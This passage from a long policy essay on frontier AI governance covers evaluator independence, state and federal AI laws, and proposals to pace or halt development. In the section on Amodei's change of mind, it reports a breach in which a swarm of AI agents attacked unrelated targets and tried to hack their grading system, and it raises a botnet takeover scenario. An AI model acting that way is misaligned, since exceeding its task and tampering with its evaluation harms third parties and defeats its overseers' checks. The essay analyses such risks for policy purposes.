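- **An internal team.** This team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
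- **An external auditor or evaluator.** An independent outsider assesses whether the controls are working.
- **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from everyone above and make sure that the company acts on them.

The accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. It had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls by December 31, 2026. Each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027, and to "aim" for the board committee to meet by then.

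The companies must hire their auditors a month before they must adopt the standards the auditors would presumably apply, which is an odd order. The auditors have no deadline for finishing. The December list also contains no test of independence, no minimum level of access and no duty to publish. A company could meet the third commitment by opening its systems to METR for years, or by paying a firm for a short annual review that nobody outside reads.

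### Whether the evaluators are independent and numerous enough

Anthropic is paying Accenture to evaluate it, though it concedes that pooled or government money would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). An evaluator that hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient. Accenture is too large to depend on one client, but it also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has other reasons to stay on good terms with AI developers. Evaluators can work without payment, at least on small projects. Transluce is accepting only computing costs, equipment and a workspace from OpenAI. By contrast, Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. He also relays a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before Goodfire turned the idea down.

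Social ties, as well as money, can make evaluators dependent on the companies they assess. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself under the independence rules for accountants. In banking, some senior US examiners cannot take paid work from a bank for a year after supervising it. OpenAI's protocols also include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

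METR's public disagreement over the July models is some evidence that these ties have not silenced it. That disagreement does not answer Gyges's other complaint, that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR can publish what Anthropic allows, describe what is missing, and leave, but it cannot block a release or order a repair. Those powers may be enough to embarrass a company that cares about its reputation for safety, but they would do little to restrain other companies.

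Evaluators also lack agreed standards. When Anthropic announced the Accenture partnership, it acknowledged that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. The AI Evaluator Forum, a body for outside evaluators, addresses part of this gap with AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* follows AEF-1, and Transluce will use the standard to describe the terms it worked under at OpenAI. Methods are harder to standardize than working conditions, though, and Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about the science of evaluation. Until evaluators agree on methods, two competent auditors could examine the same safeguards and reach different verdicts, and a company that chooses its own auditor could pick the one more likely to reach a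 favorable verdict.

Few organizations can do this work, and the companies keep turning to the same ones. Between late August and mid-November 2026, METR published its investigation of the Hugging Face breach, evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, testified to the US Senate, put six people inside Anthropic, published two reports on the company and agreed to new work at OpenAI. METR also has secrets to protect, and it reported two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models.

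The Hugging Face investigation shows how a shortage of time weakens the evidence. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six. According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators could not query the model involved, and they had so much material that they gave a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

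Even an evaluator with good access may finish too late. METR's review of Anthropic's July 15 models appeared sixteen weeks later. OpenAI released Astra only four weeks after the warning about it, while Apollo's assessment is due to take four months. If several companies release models in the same month, the few qualified evaluators will have to choose which to evaluate or evaluate them all badly.

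One option is to assess companies instead of individual models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and information about how they used and monitored AI. METR designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals, regardless of what the companies were releasing. This suits embedded evaluators well, because they can study a company's monitoring and security between releases and focus on what has changed when a new model arrives. But an assessment of a company's general practices cannot establish whether the safeguards on a particular new model work. Someone still has to test the final configuration of those safeguards before release, a check that the UK's AI Security Institute was unable to complete for GPT-5.5.

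## The case for governments with standing powers to act

When the UK's AI Security Institute could not verify the safeguards on GPT-5.5, it had no legal power to make OpenAI wait. Private evaluators such as METR also lack that power. Some people therefore want governments to hold standing powers, meaning legal authority that exists before an emergency and can be used by officials without going back to the legislature.

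A law can cover companies that would never volunteer a framework or let a private evaluator in. It also weakens the main excuse for lowering standards, which is that competitors may have lower ones. If everyone selling in a market must meet the same rule, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has to bet on its rivals being careful. (The argument is weaker across borders, since an American law has little hold on a Chinese developer with no American business.)

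Officials can also demand documents that a company would rather not share, and they have classified intelligence about weapons and hackers that no private evaluator has. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an Institute for Security and Technology commentary on OpenAI's proposals for federal law, Khan (2026) cautions that the clearances and data-sharing arrangements needed to use that intelligence in model testing mostly don't exist yet.

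Above all, a government can stop a release that a company badly wants. Senator Brian Schatz asked in September 2026 whether companies approaching "the biggest IPOs in human history" would regulate themselves at their shareholders' expense, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

### How a law can adapt without a new vote

Supporters of public authority mostly accept the objection that legislatures are too slow. They want the legislature to decide once who may act and for what purpose, then leave the rest to bodies that move faster. Several legal devices do this, and each saves time by giving up a check.

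The most common approach is to put a broad duty in the statute and the details in a code or agency rules. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and a separate Code of Practice explains how. Experts can redraft the code without reopening the Act, but elected legislators never vote on the details that determine how demanding the duty is. American agencies partly compensate for this by publishing proposed rules, considering comments and giving reasons for the final version. That takes months, but makes it harder for an agency to rewrite its rules privately to suit the companies it regulates. Khan points out that OpenAI's proposals call for adaptive institutions but omit this procedure.

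A general duty of care is faster still, because it applies to a new danger on the day it appears, even if no legislator had thought of it. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were drafting a duty that would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. However, a developer may not learn exactly what the duty required until a court decides, after the harm, that it did too little.

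Laws also need a test for which models they cover, and an agency can update that test as technology changes. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The European Commission can change that threshold unless the European Parliament or the member states object. It can also designate individual models below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

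The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill introduced in July by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, sets its threshold ten times higher. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would review the threshold at least every two years and could raise it but never lower it. This protects companies from a regulator that keeps extending its own reach. However, better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute. If a model trained with half the threshold compute turned out to be dangerous, the Under Secretary would have to ask Congress for a new law.

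Duties can also rise with risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, every developer above the compute threshold would publish a report on each new model. Developers that had also spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, with revenues above $50 million, would have to publish a safety framework and undergo annual audits. Those that had spent $10 billion, with revenues above $5 billion, would also have to retain a licensed private assessor with access to their records at any time. A growing company would take on these duties automatically, without an official having to single it out. But because no one would assess companies individually, a small laboratory with an unusually dangerous model would escape the closest scrutiny.

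Emergency orders save the most time, because officials can act before they have proved their case. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use after a "preliminary determination" that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer would get no hearing beforehand if the danger were too urgent to wait for one. The order would normally extend to modified versions of the model and to later models trained largely on its outputs, so the developer couldn't evade it by fine-tuning and renaming the model.

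Expiry dates are meant to limit the damage from such haste. The preliminary order would lapse after 45 days at most, and the Secretary would need a full written finding by then to issue a final order. The final order would last 90 days and could be renewed only on fresh findings. A mistaken order would end without anyone having to campaign against it. But a justified order could also end because officials were too busy to finish the paperwork, and the Secretary could not issue another preliminary order on the same facts.

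### What officials can do in Europe, California and New York

Suppose a model already on sale gives novices serious help in making a biological weapon. The European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, gain access to the model, and test it directly or through outside experts. A panel of independent scientists can also alert it to a danger. If the tests give serious grounds for concern, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk, and can restrict the model's sale or have it withdrawn from the European market. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

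The Code of Practice gives the Commission earlier notice of problems. Developers that sign it promise to keep a safety framework, send the Commission a report on each covered model's risks, and report serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025, but it must still meet the Act's duties and show by other means that it does.

The Commission does not license models before release, so its strongest powers are most useful once a model is on the market. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before that point, so how far it covers purely internal deployment is unclear. This seriously limits its usefulness against dangers like the Hugging Face breach, which involved an unreleased model.

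California's SB 53 gives officials much weaker powers. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Large developers must also summarize for the office their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a large developer's failure to follow its own published framework.

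In the biological weapons example, Californian officials would probably learn of the problem and could punish a company that had hidden it or broken its promises, but SB 53 gives them no power to test the model or halt its sale. The law makes a company's published promises enforceable only until the company rewrites them. The state's Department of Technology will review the law's definitions each year from 2027, but it can only recommend that the legislature change them.

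New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It shortens the reporting time to 72 hours and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. This office can add reporting requirements by regulation, so New York will be able to adapt faster than California. Fines rise to $3 million for repeated violations. The legislature originally passed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but amendments negotiated with the governor removed it. Like California's law, the act doesn't let officials take a dangerous model off the market.

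### The federal proposals of 2026

The US Commerce Department has an AI testing centre, but no law requires developers to use it. The centre began as the US AI Safety Institute, was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). The 2026 proposals differ on whether anyone should have to test a model before release and who could stop the release.

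| Proposal | Outside testing or assessment | Power over a dangerous model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's blueprint, June | Compulsory test by the federal centre before release, within a deadline | The centre recommends changes; the developer decides |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Licensed private assessors work continuously with the largest developers | The Secretary of Commerce can suspend the model first and complete the case later |
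| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar's draft, September | Undecided | The government can block a release; the company can challenge it in court |
| Warner's bill, September | A federal AI Safety Board gets access at least 45 days before release | The board sets enforceable standards and security controls |
| Anthropic's draft, October | Registered private evaluators check models | The Commerce Department must persuade a federal court to block the model |

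Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act define catastrophe in almost the same way, as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. The important difference is that the FRONTIER Act allows a model to stay suspended while the government and the company argue, whereas Anthropic's draft lets the company keep selling it until the government wins. A court can sometimes act within days, but officials would first have to assemble their evidence, much of which the company would hold.

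Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that critics also objected that, under the draft, evaluators would register with the government but need no licence. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Anthropic promised to rewrite the part that would override state laws. The draft is hard to reconcile with the company's June proposal for a system modelled on aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of any model that failed its tests.

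Both texts require an *imminent* catastrophic risk, a standard that is hard to apply to the evidence that tests produce. In August, OpenAI said only that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. A 45-day suspension would have outlasted the four weeks between that warning and the model's release, but the Secretary would first have had to decide that "cannot rule out" amounted to a present or impending danger. A power to block any model whose developer could not show that it was safe enough would avoid this problem, but it would also stop more harmless models.

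None of the proposals has become law. On September 29, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass his bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and Ted Cruz objected. Roll Call reports that Cruz thought the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and wanted a role for "independent judges". The bill would have required developers to report incidents within 30 days, or 72 hours if they posed an imminent threat to national security. Warner's earlier Secure AI Development Act also called for compulsory testing, but made incident reporting voluntary (Office of Sen. Warner (2026)). *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold (2026)) reports that Cruz's talks with John Thune, the Senate majority leader, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar had also stalled by September 29.

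Several of these proposals would also override state laws. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 among the laws the FRONTIER Act would override. Khan warns that Congress could override the state laws before the federal system works. The FRONTIER Act would give existing developers a year to publish the frameworks it requires, so if it overrode SB 53 on the day it passed, developers could go that year without a duty under either law. Congress could prevent this by keeping each state rule in force until its federal replacement applied.

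### What happens when the agency misses its deadline

OpenAI's blueprint has the most demanding testing rule on paper, because it would require a federal evaluation of all the most capable models before release. But if the centre lacked the staff or equipment to finish an evaluation in time, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan regards this as the plan's central weakness, because the rule would bind companies only as far as the centre had the staff to enforce it.

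The law might allow 30 days for each evaluation, with the centre needing all 30 and having enough specialists for only two evaluations at a time. If five companies submitted models in the same week, the centre would test two, and the other three could legally go on sale untested. Companies would have a reason to submit models when the centre was busy, and a Congress that disliked the rule could weaken it by cutting the centre's budget, without repealing it.

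Under the opposite default, where no company could release a model until the centre finished, a shortage of staff could delay harmless products for months, and officials could punish a company they disliked by working slowly. Khan suggests a limited extension when the centre misses its deadline, or funding that grows with the number of models. In the example, a 30-day extension would let the centre test four of the five models. The extension would work better still if the deadline were counted from the day the developer handed over everything the testers needed.

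Other bills leave the question open. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* describes a bill that would give the National Security Agency 21 days to test a model. The bill doesn't specify what happens if the agency needs longer, and release would not depend on the agency finishing the tests. The FRONTIER Act sets no deadline for federal testing, but its emergency orders have a similar weakness, since a suspension ends if the Secretary cannot complete the written finding within 45 days.

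The existing centre is poorly equipped to meet any such deadline. Its director resigned in July 2026 after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described it as "tiny", with no permanent leader, and reported that it had stopped publishing its research. Obernolte and Trahan's earlier draft implied funding of about $100 million a year, while Anthropic expects to spend an average of at least $200 million a year on its partnership with Accenture. Khan thinks staff would strain the centre's budget more than computing would, because running a model for tests costs far less than training it, and people who can test it can earn much more in industry.

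The FRONTIER Act would give many of the new responsibilities to its Under Secretary, but none of the nine sections in the summary from Trahan's office covers that official's staff or budget. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the bill for this.

### Expertise, capture and political misuse

Sceptics conclude from this that governments lack the expertise to regulate frontier AI. The problem is widespread. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed 24 countries and found most of them better prepared institutionally than for technical evaluation and verification. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

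But a government can buy at least some of the expertise it needs, and the UK's institute shows that a public body can do competent testing. Khan counts only about five frontier developers in the United States and argues that a government team could assess them directly. Licensing private assessors makes more sense when there are too many companies for officials to handle. A public team would also avoid the conflict of interest that arises when a company pays its own assessor. Congress could let the centre hire quickly and pay more, as it did for the programme that subsidizes American chip factories, though Khan notes that faster hiring would not close the pay gap.

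Hiring from the companies risks regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. A subtler risk is that whoever designs the measurements largely decides which models count as dangerous, however strict the statute is. Under OpenAI's blueprint, the centre and the developers would together develop ways to measure recursive self-improvement, using figures the developers supplied. Khan's remedies include published methods, independent checks on them, and cooling-off periods for staff who move between government and industry. Private evaluators face the same temptations, but a captured agency can do more harm because its approval carries the government's authority.

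Another objection is that law freezes outdated practice, as would have happened if a legislature had copied Anthropic's sixfold safety buffer into law in 2023. The adaptive devices answer that example well, because a statute can require developers to keep catastrophic risk acceptably low and leave the choice of test to rules that an agency reviews every year, as the FRONTIER Act would. The bill would also require the Under Secretary to revoke an assessor's licence if new technology made its methods obsolete.

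But agencies can be slow too. In 2022 Congress required operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents, and Khan points out that four years later the government still had no settled definition of a reportable incident. A crude definition that everyone can apply from the first day may be worth more than a better one that arrives years later.

The hardest objection to answer is that officials could misuse these powers for political ends. An official who can stop a release can threaten to do so for reasons unrelated to safety, and a company with billions of dollars at stake may give in before there is any order for a court to review. In August 2026, Senator Warner and four Democratic colleagues complained that the Trump administration's oversight of new models was unpredictable and its standards for judging them opaque (Office of Sen. Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press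 Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026)). The White House completed a voluntary testing framework that month but had not published it by September (CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026)). By November, according to PBS News, officials at the supposedly independent testing centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

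The FRONTIER Act contains some protection against this. The Secretary would have to send every emergency order to Congress within three days, prove the case at any hearing the company requested, and lift the order once the danger had passed. No other federal official could restrict a model on the same grounds. The protection would be weakest during the first 45 days, when the Secretary would need only a preliminary determination, would not have to publish the order, and could generally act without court review. Congress could let a judge examine these first orders within days while the model stayed suspended. That would meet part of Cruz's demand for independent judges without making the government wait for a court before acting.

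## The case for slowing AI development so that safeguards catch up

Companies, evaluators and governments could all work faster, but none can speed up indefinitely. People who want to slow AI development think institutions will never catch up with it by working faster, so someone has to govern the rate of progress.

The argument for slowing AI development follows from the safety buffer, the distance from danger at which a company must act. This buffer has to grow as progress speeds up unless companies respond faster. If a company needs six months to build its safeguards and progress doubles in speed, it must either act twice as far from the danger or build the safeguards in three months. Recursive self-improvement could keep accelerating progress while judges, legislators and auditors work at about their present speed. Slower progress would help all of these groups, as well as the companies,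 keep up.

AI speeds up some protective work too. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, and that its models did much of the work of finding them. But safeguards also depend on people understanding a model and agreeing on what to do about it, which is harder to automate.

Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities improve so that safeguards can keep up. Companies continue to train better models, whereas under a halt nobody trains a more capable model until, for instance, researchers can show that people would stay in control of it. In July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, asked the US government for a way to pace AI, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed their letter (MINT Lab's *Regulation and Frontier Governance* (2026)).

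### Why Amodei changed his mind

In January 2026, Amodei thought slowing AI development was essentially impossible, because autocracies would continue if democracies held back (Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*). By September he was calling for a slowdown.

Amodei gave two reasons for slowing AI development. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face breach, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that was grading them. The breach did little economic damage, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

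His September plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order. First, companies admit embedded evaluators so that outsiders can check any promise to slow down. Second, companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments where the law would prevent such agreements. Third, democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

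Amodei thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause. Models could not yet act coherently in the world or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can examine, so he believes even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

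This is a good reason to expect more from a slowdown now than in 2023, but it covers only one use of the time. During a pause in 2023, legislators could have set up a testing agency, and evaluators could have trained staff and agreed on standards, all without a dangerous model to study. The argument also doesn't establish that 2026 is the right moment, since next year's models will presumably be even more informative.

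In November, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation. Parekh summarizes them and notes that they would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they begin training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test models and can block their release or internal training.
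3. Embedded evaluators work inside the companies.
4. A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human intervention or understanding.
5. Capability thresholds block the training or deployment of models whose safety and security have not kept up.

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei also wants federal law mainly to set minimum standards, leaving states free to go further in most areas. By contrast, the bill Anthropic was circulating in October would have overridden some state laws.

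### What a speed limit would measure

One way to slow AI development is to limit the computing power used to make models more capable. OpenAI once suggested, in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, that the most advanced developers might eventually need to agree on how fast the compute used for new models could grow. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* recommends requiring companies to use a minimum share of their computing power for serving customers and for safety research. The government would adjust this minimum according to how capable models had become. A minimum of 70%, for example, would leave at most 30% for capability research. The government would measure capability with a combined score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, ideally including private tests that companies could not train for.

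Chips are fairly easy to count, but it is harder to establish what they are used for. Work that makes a model better at following instructions could be classed as safety research, product development or capability research. A fixed limit on computing power would also restrict AI development less as algorithms improved.

Thresholds avoid this problem by limiting the result. A company could not train or deploy a model beyond a certain capability until it had shown that its safeguards were adequate. This resembles an if-then commitment, except that the same rule would apply to every company. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal from GovAI, describes four ways to organize a pause. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, or agree among themselves when to pause. They could share an auditor and all pause if any model failed its tests. Or the law could require them to run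 the tests and pause if they found dangerous capabilities.

The shared auditor would give each company a strong interest in its rivals' safety, because one failure would stop them all. But every company would also have a reason to want the auditor to be lenient. Only the legal version could bind a company that refused to join.

Amodei's preferred speed limit is a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. The agency would need to define "significantly more capable", or a company that improved its models in many small steps might never have to wait. It would also need access to internal records, because outsiders cannot tell which model a company's researchers are using.

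Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment and may lengthen it, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). Staff can still use the model for safety and security work during the wait. Anthropic also paused general releases and delayed the first stage of training its next generation of models by at least six weeks.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, added a waiting period to the AI Futures Project's model of how AI might accelerate its own development. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker than the one being held back.

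Amodei hopes to gain a year or two, but these figures, which depend on a speculative model, suggest that his legal waiting period might gain only four months. In the simulation, each day of waiting added about 2.6 days of delay under the shorter rule and 2.1 under the longer one. If that ratio kept falling as the wait grew longer, a full year's delay would require a wait of roughly six months or more.

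A waiting period could be useful even if it gained little time overall, because outsiders could examine a model before it influenced its successor. METR's review of the July models took sixteen weeks, so a ninety-day wait would have covered most of it and a fourteen-day wait an eighth.

The AI Futures Project also suggests capping the capability of the models that a company may use to automate its research, with a cap that might rise over time. A company could still train a stronger model, but its researchers would have to use a weaker one until the cap rose. This should slow progress more than a short wait does, because waiting alone would not be enough to make the new model available.

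### OpenAI's shared thresholds

On November 30, the day Amodei's second essay appeared, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's proposal *People must remain in control of the future*. It argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each capability threshold. OpenAI wants the rules to be shared so that companies do not fall behind for being cautious. In September, its *AI policy window* had already called for common standards on when development should slow or stop.

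OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, at each point, assigns a probability to every word or part of a word that might come next. If it gave the *N* pieces of text that actually came next the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

perplexity = exp[−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*]

A model that gave each correct word a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A probability of one in two would give a perplexity of 2, so lower scores are better. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ" and has published its own scores.

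Perplexity is useful as a common measure because it takes little computation, changes gradually as models improve, and depends much less on skilful prompting than most capability tests. But companies could compare scores only if they used the same text, adjusted for the different ways their models divide it up, and kept it out of their training data. A model can also become much better at working as an agent, through further training or better tools, without predicting ordinary text any better. And OpenAI wants to limit how far a model exceeds people, which perplexity does not show because guessing the next word is a poor measure of human intelligence.

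OpenAI would use perplexity alongside other tests, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). A perplexity score could help show when a model needs closer scrutiny, but reviewers would still have to judge its safeguards. OpenAI thinks the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but it doesn't specify what evidence would settle that.

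As Constantin points out, the proposal also leaves out where the first limit should be, who would check compliance and what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a fair description of the current text. A moving limit can still restrain a company if someone other than the company decides when to move it, but OpenAI has not said who that would be.

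### The case for stopping altogether

Advocates of a halt think that pacing only postpones the danger. The mathematician Olle Häggström compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres per hour through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. After Amodei's September essay, he likened pacing to slowing to 50 when the driver ought to stop. After reading the details in November, he revised the figure to 85 (Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). He calculates that Anthropic's policy of waiting 14 days per model generation would gain only 84 days, even if loss of control were six generations away and nothing advanced during the waits.

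Amodei would answer that current models reveal how alignment fails and give researchers a chance to fix it. Whether pacing is enough depends largely on whether lessons from these models carry over to much more capable ones. If they do, a moderate slowdown could help a great deal. Otherwise, researchers could use the extra months well and still be unprepared. In that case a halt is safer, though it would never end unless researchers had some way to make progress during it.

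A halt is also simpler to define. Officials enforcing a ban on very large training runs only need to find such a run, while a waiting period requires them to know which model helped with which experiment.

Some advocates want companies to stop AI development even if their rivals continue. Häggström supports this position, called "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA). He holds that anyone on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or avoid it, whatever others do. Amodei regards stopping as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the world would lose great benefits. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Häggström's principle is hard to fault if whether disaster happens depends on one company's work. It is less clear what a company should do if its departure would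 leave the race to less careful competitors, although a leading developer that stopped and explained why might change what governments were willing to do.

Other advocates prefer an international agreement to delay superintelligence until developers can build it safely. They admit that the agreement would sacrifice useful AI, give up the American lead and impose costs on industry and financial markets, but they consider the race to build superintelligence more dangerous.

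Anthropic's critics also include the signatories of *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which appeared on November 18, the day before the company sold shares to the public. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, led the statement, which had more than 1,000 signatories within a week, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The statement accuses Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about, quietly weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that serve its own interests.

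The signatories agree more about Anthropic than about how fast AI should develop. They include Nate Soares, whose Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants an international halt, and Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, who founded a movement for accelerating technology. The statement doesn't recommend a pace. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) goes further and condemns the pursuit of self-improving AI as such. For critics who share that view, a two-week wait between rounds of self-improvement still accepts the practice they oppose.

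### China and verification

Parekh reports Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. A lead that small limits how far the United States could slow down alone. The four-month delay that Gould and Bostock calculated would fit within it, but the year or two that Amodei hopes for would use it up.

Amodei argues that export controls on advanced chips would slow Chinese developers and so give American ones more room to slow down. He also wants the United States to seek China's cooperation on safety, and he welcomes the hotline for reporting AI incidents that the White House has agreed with Beijing. These two aims are in tension, since China has little reason to accept a slower pace designed to preserve an American lead. Narrower cooperation may be easier, because neither government would want a swarm of AI agents attacking its networks.

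Supporters of a halt reject the idea that the lead matters so much. They argue that if nobody can control a superintelligence, neither country gains from building it first, and the Chinese government has as much reason to stop as the American one. That argument works only if leaders in both countries believe that nobody can control it. A government that expects to control the technology will see a rival's restraint as an opportunity.

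Each side would also want proof that the other was complying. Large data centres are hard to hide, but an inspector outside the building cannot easily tell whether the chips are training a new model or serving customers. Closer inspection could expose commercial or military secrets. Embedded evaluators might solve much of this problem within the United States, but China is unlikely to let Americans read its developers' internal records. Countries could verify a cap on large training runs more easily than a waiting period, so an international agreement might have to use a cruder rule than a domestic law.

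### Antitrust, delayed benefits and who gains

American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce, and a joint promise to delay better models could look like such an agreement. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warned in June that the law might prevent the coordinated, verified pause that Anthropic had raised as a possibility. Amodei accepts that some kinds of coordination would need government support. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. For now, a company can safely promise to slow only its own development. Legislation limiting the pace of development could avoid the dispute, because each company could obey it without making an agreement with the others.

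Delay would also lead to preventable deaths if AI speeds up medicine as much as its developers expect. Amodei takes this seriously. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he believes AI could help cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Under pacing, doctors and scientists could still use existing models, and a delay of a few months is short compared with the years new treatments spend in trials. A long halt would be much harder to defend unless the risk of catastrophe were correspondingly large.

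Pacing might also protect the companies that are already ahead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive, Amodei, proposed slowing it down. In a companion piece, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he adds that Amodei's concern did not lead him to delay the sale of Anthropic's shares, which later raised more than $81 billion.

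Whether a slowdown would benefit the leading companies depends on the rule. A waiting period for models that advance the frontier falls hardest on the company in front, because its rivals can use the time to catch up. A limit on every company's research computing would tend to preserve the current ranking, and the richest companies could most easily afford expensive compulsory audits. Karpf's more basic complaint is that the evaluators in Amodei's September plan, unlike bank supervisors, were not backed by government penalties. Amodei largely accepted this point in his November proposal, which would give testers the power to block a model but would need an act of Congress.

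OpenAI says that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political scientist Hélène Landemore proposes making that decision through a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and national governments. Such an assembly would have a better claim than any chief executive to decide how much risk people should accept in exchange for faster cures. It could not meet every time a company finished training a model, so an agency would still have to turn its decision into thresholds and enforce them.

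## The case for building resilience instead of forecasting danger

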